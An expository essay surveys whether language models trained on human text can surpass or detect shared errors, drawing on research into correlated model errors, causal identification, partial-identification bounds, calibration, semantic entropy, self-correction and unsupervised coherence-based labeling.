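Training many models and letting them vote corrects errors only if the models' errors are independent, and the evidence suggests they are not. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared answers from hundreds of models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33 percent. On the other, which had more options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

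Models from the same company agreed more in their errors, as did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they had neither in common. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction matters because two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right on 81 percent of questions by chance. Their measure is

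(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

and it rose with the models' capability.

Models can agree on a wrong answer without having inherited a false belief from shared training text. Test writers make some wrong options more tempting than others, so even two students who had never met would choose the same wrong option more often than chance. Mistakes in the answer key also increase apparent agreement in error. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions on a difficult test that all 37 of its models got wrong. On one of them, all 37 gave the same one of nine wrong answers, which could be a shared error or a mistake in the key. A vote among the models corrects none of these errors, but only some of them are false beliefs about the world.

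Developers often use models to grade other models in testing and training, and shared errors affect these grades too. A grader marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that each grader they examined tended to overrate models less accurate than itself. Goel and colleagues found that graders gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own.

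Voting among models can still help. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that a vote across independently trained models can select better answers than a model trained to score reasoning steps, if the voters' errors differ enough. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, also treats weakly correlated errors as central. He cites research suggesting that even human crowds often do only modestly better than a randomly chosen member, and that their reputation rests partly on a few famous successes.

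### Tycho Brahe's journal

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence would probably cause human extinction, think a model could surpass its human sources in a different way. In *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, they give the example of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the positions of the planets in the late 1500s but never found the laws behind them.

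Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a model trained only on text from before 1602 that has to predict each position of Mars in Brahe's journal. Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars, but about every two years it turns back for a while. The better the model predicts these turns, the lower its loss. Training therefore strengthens whatever inside the model works out how planets move, whether or not Brahe worked it out himself. They conclude that learning to predict humans is enough, in principle, for a model to surpass them, but add that current systems do not seem to have quite reached that point.

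The core of the argument is sound and doesn't depend on voting. Brahe believed that the planets circle the sun while the sun circles the earth, but his journal records what he saw. A model that predicted positions from a faulty theory would incur a higher loss whenever Mars wasn't where the theory put it. Even small improvements lower the loss. Kepler rejected one of his own theories because it missed some of Brahe's observations by 8 arcminutes, about a quarter of the moon's width. If a better theory makes a model's typical error four times smaller, the model can concentrate its probability on a quarter as many positions, which lowers the loss by ln 4 ≈ 1.4 for every entry.

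Even measurements present two difficulties. First, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine training the model on and on, but Brahe's journal is finite, and a large model could lower its loss just as well by memorizing it. Training rewards understanding Mars most when each entry is new to the model. Second, the model may predict well without reaching full understanding. In the orbit experiments, networks predicted planets almost perfectly without consistently using a law of force, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge such results in a note. Still, a network that had found only Kepler's ellipses would have learned more about planetary motion than Brahe knew. The experiments count against the claim that prediction must lead to the deepest explanation, but not against the claim that a model can surpass its source.

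The argument is much weaker where people recorded only their opinions. If Brahe had filled his journal with explanations of why the planets move, the best prediction of the next page would have been more of his theory, including its mistakes. Even if a model had learned a better theory, writing it down would not improve its predictions of the journal. The same problem applies to the claim that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, which many people have written down but hardly anyone has checked by recording their luck for the next seven years.

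Yudkowsky and Soares also mention AlphaGo, a program that learned from human games of Go and went on to beat the best players. Besides learning from those games, it could play a game to the end and apply the rules to see who had won, a kind of check that doesn't exist for most opinions.

Many real records mix human judgments with measured outcomes. In a hospital chart, a doctor might write that a lump is probably harmless, and a week later the laboratory adds the biopsy result. Training a model to predict such charts rewards it for imitating the doctor's note, including the doctor's usual mistakes, and for predicting the biopsy result more accurately than the doctor would. The model could become better than any doctor at predicting biopsies and still write "probably harmless" when asked to continue a chart, because that is what the doctor would have written. To get the better prediction,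 someone would have to ask the model what the biopsy will show.

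## Errors that leave no trace in the data

A hospital chart eventually records the result of a biopsy, so training penalizes a model that predicts it badly. But no chart records how a patient who had surgery would have done without it, so a model could be wrong about that for every patient and still predict the charts as well as any model can.

If two possible worlds would produce the same record but differ in the answer to some question, no analysis of the record can show which answer is right. Economists say that such a record does not identify the answer. Tjalling Koopmans defined the idea in 1949 by asking whether unlimited observations, which remove the role of chance, would answer the question. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, contrasts identification problems with statistical imprecision, which more data reduce. A poll of 1,000 people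 has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, and a poll of 100,000 about 0.3. But if the pollsters call only landlines, more calls won't reveal what people without landlines think.

When two possible worlds produce the same data, a system that receives that data gives any particular answer with the same probability p in both. If that answer is right in the first world and wrong in the second, the system's error rate is 1 − p in the first and at least p in the second, so it errs at least half the time in one of them. *Identifiability of Relational Queries in Multi-View Pretraining* (2026) proves a lower bound of this kind on the error rate for any predictor, whatever its size.

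### Two lamps and a hidden coin

Suppose a machine has two lamps, X and Y. A log of a million readings shows them always on together or off together, each half the time. Perhaps a coin toss hidden in the machine switches X, and a wire from X switches Y. Or perhaps there is no wire, and the hidden coin switches both lamps. With 1 for on and 0 for off, the two worlds are

direct cause: X = coin, Y = X

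hidden coin: X = coin, Y = coin

Both produce the same log. They come apart only if someone sets X to 1 by hand, which disconnects X from the coin. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as do(X = 1), to distinguish it from merely seeing that X is 1:

P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 1 in both worlds

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 1 with the direct cause and 1/2 with the hidden coin

A model could predict the log perfectly and have no basis for choosing between 1 and 1/2.

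*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary hospital where a quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Nearly all the resistant patients have high blood pressure, and nobody else does. Doctors give a drug to 90 percent of patients with high blood pressure and 10 percent of the rest. All resistant patients who take the drug survive, and all other patients who take it die. Without it, 70 percent of resistant patients and 30 percent of the others survive. The drug looks excellent in the charts because most of the people who take it are resistant, but survival would fall if everyone took it.

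Bareinboim and colleagues describe a second hospital where the drug does nothing, and hidden factors determine both who gets it and who survives. They choose these factors so that the hospital's charts match the first hospital's, including the blood pressure readings.

| Survival | Drug harms on average | Drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who took the drug | 74% | 74% |
| Patients who did not | 32% | 32% |
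| If everyone took it | 25% | 44% |
| If nobody took it | 40% | 44% |

An analyst could calculate the 25 and 40 percent from the charts by comparing patients with the same blood pressure. The calculation assumes that, among these patients, nothing hidden affects both the prescription and the outcome. In the hospital where the drug does nothing, this assumption is false, but the same calculation on the same charts would still give 25 and 40 percent. Causal inference always needs more assumptions than describing associations does, as Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) explain in *Causal Inference*.

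### The causal hierarchy theorem

Pearl sorts questions about a system into three layers, which he calls seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers questions such as how often headaches clear up among people who took aspirin. Doing covers whether my headache will clear up if I take one. Imagining covers whether my headache, which cleared up after I took an aspirin, would have cleared up without it.

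Bareinboim and colleagues prove in their causal hierarchy theorem that, for almost every system, complete knowledge of one layer leaves some questions in the next layer open. The theorem applies to systems with finitely many observed variables, each with finitely many possible values, and no loops in which a variable affects itself through others. "Almost every" means that a system drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

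For every system, there is a possible alternative that produces the same observations but responds differently to some intervention. If the observed variables are related, the alternative can replace all their effects on each other with one hidden common cause. If they are unrelated, it can include an effect that the observations don't reveal. For example, suppose half of the patients who take a drug survive, as do half of those who don't. A quarter of all patients might be people whom doctors never treat, who all die, and whom the drug would save. Giving the drug to everyone would then raise survival to 75 percent, but the patients' records would not show this.

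Experiments can show what happens when we act but leave open what would have happened if we had acted differently. Suppose that in a large randomized trial, half of the patients who take a drug survive, and so do half of those who don't. The drug may do nothing, or it may save everyone who would otherwise have died and kill everyone who would otherwise have lived. A patient who took the drug and died would have died anyway in the first case, but would have lived without it in the second. No trial can distinguish these cases, because nobody can both take the drug and not take it. The directly wired lamps are a rare exception, because experiments showing that Y always follows X also settle whether Y would have been off if X had been off.

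The theorem guarantees only that some causal questions stay open, and its "almost every" refers to a space of mathematical models, which need not resemble the mix of systems in nature. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a general impossibility result, since modest assumptions can often make a question answerable. For example, *FADO* (2026) considers systems in which effects are proportional to their causes. In these systems, observation alone can reveal which variable influences which only if the random disturbances do not follow a bell curve. Bareinboim (2025) later wrote that whether a causal question has a computable answer depends on the question, the assumptions and the kind of data available.

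### How far missing cases can mislead

Identification problems also arise in simple counting. Suppose a clinic treats 1,000 patients and later has records for 600 of them, or 60 percent. Of those 600, 70 percent recovered, which makes 420 people. If none of the 400 missing patients recovered, the overall rate is 42 percent. If all of them did, it is 82 percent. In general,

recorded share × rate among recorded ≤ true rate ≤ recorded share × rate among recorded + missing share

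Manski has worked on bounds like these since 1989. The range is as wide as the missing share, here 40 percentage points. With a million patients and the same follow-up rate, the margin of error due to chance would shrink from about 3 points to 0.1, but the range would still run from 42 to 82 percent.

Assuming that the missing patients are like the recorded ones gives a single answer, 70 percent. Manski thinks this assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal experiment, and it would be false if patients were missing because they had died. Weaker assumptions narrow the range without reducing it to a single figure. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) examines an HIV survey in Malawi in which some results were missing because of careless data collection or because people had moved away. It treats both reasons as unrelated to infection. If the clinic had lost 100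 of its 400 missing files through carelessness, the other 900 patients would still be representative, and the range would narrow to 47 to 80 percent (420/900 to 720/900).

In one of Manski's examples, the survival rates of three clinicians' patients lie between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. If all three groups have the same true rate, it must be between 0.5 and 0.6, where the ranges overlap. The data would have refuted this assumption if two of the ranges had not overlapped, but the assumption could still be false when they do. Under what Manski calls the "law of decreasing credibility", stronger assumptions give sharper but less credible conclusions.

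Half of the data needed to measure a treatment's effect is always missing, because each patient's outcome is observed only with the treatment or only without it. In Bareinboim and colleagues' hospital example, 29 percent of patients took the drug. Based on the charts alone, survival could be anywhere from 21.5 to 92.5 percent if everyone took it, and from 22.7 to 51.7 percent if nobody did, so the drug could change survival by anything from −30 to +70 percentage points. For any yes-or-no outcome, this range is 100 points wide, half as wide as it would be with no data, and always includes zero. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) concludes that without assumptions, such data can't show whether a treatment helps or harms on average.

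Some statisticians find such wide ranges of little use. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that William Cochran tried worst-case bounds on surveys in the 1950s and abandoned them as too conservative. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) calls Manski's approach principled but objects to reporting the bounds alone, because two datasets can give the same bounds even if only one contains good evidence that the treatment helps a particular group. These are fair complaints about presentation, but they do not narrow the ranges.

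Missing data is usually a worse problem for a model trained on text than for the clinic, which at least knows that 400 patients are missing. Nobody knows how many failed experiments or uneventful days are missing from the web, so even the width of the range is uncertain.

### Experiments that other people have done

Human text contains much more than logs of lamps, including accounts of what happened when people changed something. A single repair note in which someone switched X on by hand and Y stayed dark would rule out the wire.

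Pearl once argued that systems trained only on observations could not answer questions about interventions. In Mackenzie's (2023) interview *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, he said that ChatGPT had made him reconsider, because he hadn't allowed for text that itself contains causal information. He had asked it whether a prisoner shot by two riflemen, who both fire on a captain's signal, would have lived if one of them had held his fire. After some prompting, it explained that the other rifleman's shot would still have killed him. Pearl still maintained that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own and would need the same help with a similar problem about vaccination.

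Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, tested how much a learner can get from other people's experiments. They trained a network purely to imitate recordings of an expert program. Each recording had five variables, A to E, with a new set of causal links among them. The expert set each variable in turn to see what changed, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. D never influenced E in the training recordings, even indirectly, but in the hardest test E depended mainly on D. The network still came close to the best possible score after running its own experiments, which it needed because watching the variables was not enough. Its choices also matched the expert's better than simple rules based on correlations did.

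So the network had learned from recordings how to find causes that were not in them. But the recordings included an expert's interventions, which the log of the lamps lacks. Lampinen and colleagues similarly point out that the results of an experiment are still experimental evidence for someone who only reads about them in a scientific paper.

Explanations helped too. In another of their tasks, the rewarded object always stood out in color, shape and texture at once, so the rewards could not show which feature mattered. Networks that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose objects by shape when no single object stood out in all three features. The researchers then gave Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, four worked examples of finding the feature that mattered. It could apply the method to a feature that had not mattered in any of the examples,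 but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

These were small, tidy problems with few possible experiments, and Lampinen and colleagues do not claim that passive learning is as good as active learning. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) are more skeptical, conjecturing in *Causal Parrots* that when language models answer causal questions correctly, they are reciting causal facts from their training text. The experiments with held-out causes count against the broader claim that passive learners can only recite, but they do not show how often large models do more.

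Recitation may be good enough for someone who wants to know whether an answer is true, since a model that accurately repeats the result of a sound trial is as reliable on that point as the trial. But not all causal claims in text come from experiments. If hundreds of doctors look at the hospital's charts and write that the drug saves lives, a model learns a causal claim with no experiment behind it. The doctors' agreement adds no evidence, because they all made the same mistake. According to a summary of *Aleksander Molak interviews Judea Pearl*, Pearl has described the output of language models as a "salad of rumors". That seems about right for subjects on which nobody has run trials, but too harsh where the text contains good ones.

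Poor causal reasoning is a separate problem. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) argues that language models struggle with counterfactual questions, about what would have happened otherwise, because they train only on factual data. But text also contains trials and discussions of what might have been, which this explanation leaves out. Other recent tests include *The Illusion of What If* (2026), on counterfactual reasoning, and *ACED-Bench* (2026), on how AI agents acquire causal evidence and act on it. If a test supplies enough information to determine the answer, the score measures how well a system reasons, not what it would do when the information is insufficient.

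*What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) comes closer to testing this, because it keeps the true effect the same while changing what a system can observe. It points out that an estimate may be close to the true effect even when the observations do not identify it. Such an estimate would still get full marks for accuracy.

### What simplicity can decide

When the record leaves several worlds open, a learner that has to answer will rely on its prior, meaning how plausible it finds each world before it sees the data. For the lamps, Bayes' rule gives

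odds after the log = odds before × P(log | direct cause) / P(log | hidden coin)

The log is equally likely in both worlds, so the fraction is 1 and the odds never change. Someone who starts out 80 percent sure of the wire is still 80 percent sure after a million readings. To estimate the probability that Y = 1 when someone sets X to 1, this person would average the two worlds and get 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, but the correct figure is 1 if the wire exists and 0.5 if it doesn't. *FADO* proves more generally that, with unlimited observational data, the estimate settles on the average of the worlds that fit the data, weighted by the prior.

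The usual recommendation is to prefer the simplest explanation (Occam's razor). The philosopher Richard Swinburne holds that simplicity is itself evidence of truth. Manski replies that he knows of no serious foundation for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, however one defines "simple". He also cites a more modest defense by Tom Sterkenburg, which draws on statistical learning theory and does not assume that the truth is simple. In that theory, a very flexible rule can fit past data by accident and then fail on new data, while a rule from a small set of simple ones is less likely to. This is a good reason to prefer simple rules when the candidates make different predictions about the next reading. The two lamp worlds agree on every reading the log could ever contain, so preferring the simpler one could never improve predictions of those readings.

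It is also not obvious which lamp world is simpler, since each has one coin and two rules. A preference for worlds without hidden causes would favor a wire between the lamps, but it wouldn't settle which way the wire runs. If Y switches X, the log is again the same, but setting X to 1 by hand leaves Y on only half the time. The two wired worlds are equally simple, because swapping the labels turns one into the other. Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor that favors worlds with short computer programs, likewise sets only the odds of each world before the log is seen.

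Still, nobody could reason without some preference for simple explanations. It is sensible to doubt that a drug would save exactly those patients whom doctors never treat, because that would be a strange coincidence. But background knowledge is often a better guide than simplicity. Anyone who knows that doctors prescribe according to a patient's condition will suspect a hidden common cause in hospital charts, even though it complicates the explanation. The simplest reading of the imaginary hospital's charts, that the drug saves lives, is false in both of the worlds that Bareinboim and colleagues describe.

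Manski recommends keeping all the hypotheses that fit and choosing an action that does reasonably well under each. One rule for this, minimax regret, selects the action whose worst possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. Suppose the hospital must treat everyone alike. Under the bounds from the charts, survival could be up to 30 points lower than under the best choice if everyone gets the drug, and up to 70 points lower if no one does, so the rule favors giving it. If the hospital considers only the two worlds in the table, the rule favors withholding the drug, because that is at least as good in both. The choice depends on which worlds the hospital is willing to rule out, and the charts contain no evidence for that decision.

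## Checking beliefs from the inside

The phone app could find its false junction by comparing its map with the old directions. A language model normally cannot look up the text it learned from, so it has to compare its beliefs with each other or with those of other models. Researchers have developed several checks of this kind. They need no new information about the world, but each misses certain errors.

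### How sure the model says it is

The simplest check is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. If the model is well calibrated, a user can rely on the confident answers and verify the rest. Researchers test calibration on questions with known answers, often using the Brier score, which is the average of

(stated probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the confidence a model reports in its answer and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A model that reports 90 percent confidence scores 0.01 when it is right and 0.81 when it is wrong. One that guesses at random among four options and reports 25 percent confidence averages 0.1875.

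*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) traces the study of overconfidence in neural networks back to 2017. Work from 2022 showed that language models carry information about what they know, but later studies found that they express much more confidence than their accuracy warrants. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) also found overconfidence in 11 models from 2024 and 2025, with average confidence of 88 percent and accuracy of 79 percent.

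The models were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, as people are. To vary only the difficulty, Michael and colleagues had the models guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and an age already reached. The models also estimated the probability that each guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, which was compared with the real probability from American life tables. For the one-year range, the models' average estimate was 34 percent, but the real probability was only 10 percent. Over all ranges, reasoning models were almost perfectly calibrated on average (54 percent estimated, 54 percent actual), while ordinary chat models were overconfident (67 percent estimated, 53 percent actual).

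Results for newer models vary widely. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, including some that only a person who had been there could answer, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best (lowest) Brier scores, at 0.103, and five models did worse than the 0.1875 expected from blind guessing. One volunteer with internet access scored 0.105, but one person is too small a sample for a reliable comparison. Brier scores also improve when a model knows more answers, so they do not measure calibration alone.

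In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98 percent confidence but was right about 82 percent of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated, but became mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models judged which answer a 17-year-old had written. For five of them, stated confidence gave no useful indication of whether they were right. The paper concludes that the confidence figure depended mostly on which model gave it. One possible cause it cites is that training by imitation tends to preserve calibration, while reinforcement learning tends to produce overconfidence.

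Khaitan and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of settling. They excluded 13, mostly because someone had already settled them or the wording was faulty. For the other 87, the model's estimated chance of success averaged 62 percent, but it settled only nine, or 10 percent. A constant estimate of 50 percent would have earned a better Brier score.

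The estimates were still useful for ranking. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75 percent or higher, and 5 of the other 70. The AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, was 0.71. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The design probably exaggerated the overconfidence, because a model that picks the problems it rates highly will pick many it has overrated. The estimates also concern what the model can do, not whether its beliefs about the world are true.

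A shared error can make an otherwise well-calibrated model highly confident in a false claim. If nearly every writer makes the same mistake and nothing in the training text casts doubt on it, the text supports the mistake as strongly as it would a true statement. Good results on a calibration test do not rule this out, because researchers can only test calibration on questions whose answers they know.

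### Asking the same question again

Anyone who compared DeepSeek-V3's three dates for Adam Kalai's birthday would know that at least two were wrong, even without knowing the right one. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this idea into a measurement:

1. Ask the model the same question several times at a temperature above zero. Farquhar and colleagues usually collected ten answers.
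2. Group the answers by meaning. "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong together because, as answers to the same question, each implies the other. A language model or a smaller program makes these comparisons.
3. Work out each group's share of the answers, p.
4. Calculate the semantic entropy, H = −Σ p ln p.

*HalluScan* (2026) gives the same formula. The standard version in the original work also accounts for the probability the model gave each answer, but simple counting performed about as well. A high H suggests that the model is guessing. H is 0 if all ten answers mean the same, 1.03 if they fall into groups of five, three and two, and ln 10 ≈ 2.30 if they all differ.

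Grouping answers by meaning clearly improves the detection of wrong answers. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated from exact wordings and 0.70 for asking the model whether its answer was true. The grouping sometimes goes wrong. One model answered a question about the launch of a television service sometimes with the full date and sometimes with only the year, and the method raised a false alarm because it treated the answers as conflicting.

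The method catches what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, wrong answers that change for irrelevant reasons, such as the random numbers used in sampling. They say it does not catch errors a model makes consistently, such as misconceptions learned from its training data.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how poorly semantic entropy detects errors that a model repeats consistently. They called an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all meant the same as the model's most probable answer. In four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. It can do worse than guessing because a self-consistent error has an entropy of about zero by definition, while some right answers vary a little.

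Larger models in the Qwen and Llama families made far fewer errors that varied when a question was repeated than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent errors, where the wrong answer stays the same. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may differ. If the pattern holds, repeated questioning will miss a growing share of the errors in better models.

A second model can help detect errors that the first makes consistently. A much larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where one Qwen model made a self-consistent error. Kim and colleagues found far more overlap between models, but they looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong, which offer few wrong answers. Tan and colleagues trained a detector on the internal activity of a second model as it processed the first model's answer. Adding this to a detector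 that used only the first model's activity raised the AUROC for one Llama model's self-consistent errors on science questions from 0.79 to 0.87.

### Reviewing an answer

A model can also reread its answer and look for mistakes. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested this on reasoning problems without outside feedback. The models struggled to correct themselves and sometimes became less accurate. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) also describes work in which leading models of the time could not reliably find mistakes even in simple, unambiguous cases.

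Accuracy can fall because a review changes right answers as well as wrong ones. If a is the accuracy before the review, u the share of right answers that it spoils and v the share of wrong answers that it repairs, then

accuracy after review = a(1 − u) + (1 − a)v

Suppose a model gets 80 percent of its answers right, then spoils 10 percent of those when it reviews them. It must correct 40 percent of its wrong answers to keep its accuracy from falling. At 95 percent accuracy, it would have to correct 19 percent of its wrong answers to make up for spoiling 1 percent of its right ones. Outside feedback makes this much easier. For example, a programmer's tests show which programs fail, so the model can leave the others alone.

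Those studies predate today's reasoning models. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards should encourage a model to go back and fix a bad step, though such rewards exist mainly in subjects such as mathematics and programming. The calibration studies offer only indirect evidence, because better confidence estimates do not prove that a model finds its own mistakes. Besides the life-table results, ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but was 0.121 at the highest. They also cite a 2025 benchmark on which training for reasoning made models worse at declining unanswerable questions.

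The conjecture experiment shows how much careful review can achieve with a recent model. A separate copy of the model checked each proposed proof, and then Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs line by line, checked the formal version. Models also translated the formal statements back into English and compared them with the originals, which exposed a missing condition in a draft.

But two of the answers that passed were correct only for a faulty version of the question. In one, the wording allowed a number to be zero, so the equation imposed no real condition. The reasoning was valid but started from a wrong premise. The model had also listed as open five conjectures that mathematicians had already settled. It could have learned this from the literature, but not by checking its own proofs.

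### Grading judges without an answer key

Comparing several judges' answers can reveal how accurate each judge is, even if nobody knows the right answers. According to *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014), the statisticians Dawid and Skene were perhaps the first to define this estimation problem, in 1979.

In the simplest case, judges answer yes-or-no questions, and the correct answer is yes for half of them. Each judge is as accurate when the answer is yes as when it is no, and the judges' errors are independent. A judge's skill here means 2 × accuracy − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one who guesses. If three judges have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their skills are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4.

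The first two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

They disagree on the other 0.26, so their agreement minus their disagreement is 0.48, which is the product of their skills, 0.8 × 0.6. In the same way, the first and third judges score 0.32, and the second and third score 0.24. An observer can count all three scores without an answer key. Multiplying the two that involve the first judge and dividing by the third cancels the other judges' skills:

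0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64 = 0.8²

The first judge's skill is therefore 0.8 and their accuracy 0.9. The same steps give skills of 0.6 and 0.4 for the other two. These skills can then be used to give the better judges more weight. *Vector Prism* (2025) proves that, under similar assumptions, this works better than a simple majority vote.

In real cases, yes may be more common than no, and a judge may be better at recognizing one than the other. *SkillAggregation* (2024) describes how Dawid and Skene's own method handles this. The method starts with random accuracies of at least 50 percent, uses them to estimate how likely each answer is to be yes, recalculates the accuracies from those estimates, and repeats these steps until the numbers settle. The result may be better than similar solutions but not the best overall. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023)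 criticizes a related method for reducing the judges' full pattern of votes to simple rates of agreement.

The formula fails when the judges share errors. Suppose the same mistake misleads all three judges on 20 percent of the questions, and they have the accuracies above on the rest. The first pair's score rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.48 = 0.584, and the other two pairs' scores rise to 0.456 and 0.392.

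| Judge | True accuracy | Accuracy according to the formula |
|---|---|---|
| First | 72% | 91% |
| Second | 64% | 85% |
| Third | 56% | 78% |

The shared mistake makes every judge worse, but the formula rates all three higher than before. A fourth judge could expose the problem, because the formula would then give several estimates of each judge's skill, and these might conflict. But if the judges were all equally accurate, their pairwise scores would fit the formula perfectly despite the shared mistake. Language models' errors overlap, which shows that they are far from independent judges.

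The formula also does not show whether the judges are all better than chance or all worse. Judges with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 have skills of −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4, and the products are again 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) calls this a sign ambiguity. It is an identification problem like that of the two lamps, because swapping yes and no in the answer key leaves every vote unchanged. A few questions with known answers would resolve it, but more votes would not. Without known answers, one has to assume that most of the judges do better than chance, which is risky on subjects where misconceptions are common.

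### When coherence is evidence of truth

A single model can also check whether its beliefs are consistent. If some of them contradict each other, at least one of them is false. Finding no contradictions is harder to interpret, because false statements can also be consistent with each other, as they are in a good detective novel.

Philosophers often approach this question through witnesses. Suppose one of ten equally likely suspects committed a burglary. Each witness names the culprit half the time and otherwise names one of the other nine at random. If one witness names Smith, the probability that Smith did it is 50 percent. If a second, independent witness also names Smith, the odds are

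0.1 × 0.5² : 0.9 × (0.5/9)² = 9 : 1

and the probability is 90 percent. If the second witness only repeats the first, it stays at 50 percent. If both witnesses pick names out of a hat, their agreement means nothing and the probability stays at 10 percent.

Agreement is evidence if the sources are independent and each is somewhat reliable on its own. But even under these conditions, Bovens and Hartmann argue in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, no general ranking of sets of claims by coherence can guarantee that a more coherent set is more likely to be true.

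An example with three claims, each from a different witness, illustrates the difficulty. Let x be the chance that a witness makes a claim if it is false, divided by the chance if it is true, so that a small x means a good witness. Let a₀, a₁, a₂ and a₃ be the probabilities, before anyone speaks, that none, one, two or all three of the claims are false. After the witnesses have spoken,

probability that all three are true = a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³)

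Both sets in the table start with a 10 percent chance that all three claims are true.

| | One false | Two false | Three false | All true, good witnesses (x = 0.1) | All true, poor witnesses (x = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 20% | 0% | 70% | 83% | 35% |
| Set B | 10% | 80% | 0% | 85% | 29% |

Set B is more likely to be true if the witnesses are good, and set A if they are poor. A ranking based only on how well the claims fit together must put the same set first in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

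Erik Olsson reached a similar result in his book *Against Coherence*. As its review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* explains, he showed from several seemingly reasonable assumptions that there is no measure of coherence by which more coherent beliefs are more likely to be true, other things being equal. *On the alleged impossibility of coherence* (2007) replies that defenders of coherence have several ways to avoid both results. This dispute is about general measures of coherence, so it doesn't affect the burglary example.

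The more serious difficulty for a language model is that many of its beliefs aren't independent. They come from the same texts, or from texts that copied each other, so their agreement may add little evidence, as when one witness repeats what another has said.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

Coherence can nevertheless work surprisingly well in practice. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which labels thousands of claims as true or false without an answer key. It searches for the labels with the highest score:

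score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

To measure mutual predictability, the algorithm hides one claim's label, shows a pretrained model the other labeled claims, and records the log probability the model gives the hidden label. It repeats this for every claim and adds up the results. The second term penalizes contradictions, such as two different answers to a math problem both being labeled true, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Without the penalty, the algorithm could get a high score by labeling everything true, and on one task it almost always reached a trivial solution of this kind.

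The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. At each step it picks a claim, gives it the label that the model finds most likely, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. Early in the search, it also keeps some changes that lower the score, which makes it less likely to get stuck with bad labels.

Wen and colleagues then trained Llama models on ICM's labels and compared them with models trained on labels from an answer key or from people.

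| Task | ICM's labels | Other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a solution to a math problem is correct | 77.0% | 78.1% (answer key) |
| Judge whether an answer in TruthfulQA is true | 90.9% | 92.0% (answer key) |
| Pick the more helpful and harmless response | 68.0% | 65.5% (human raters) |
| Pick which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% (answer key) |

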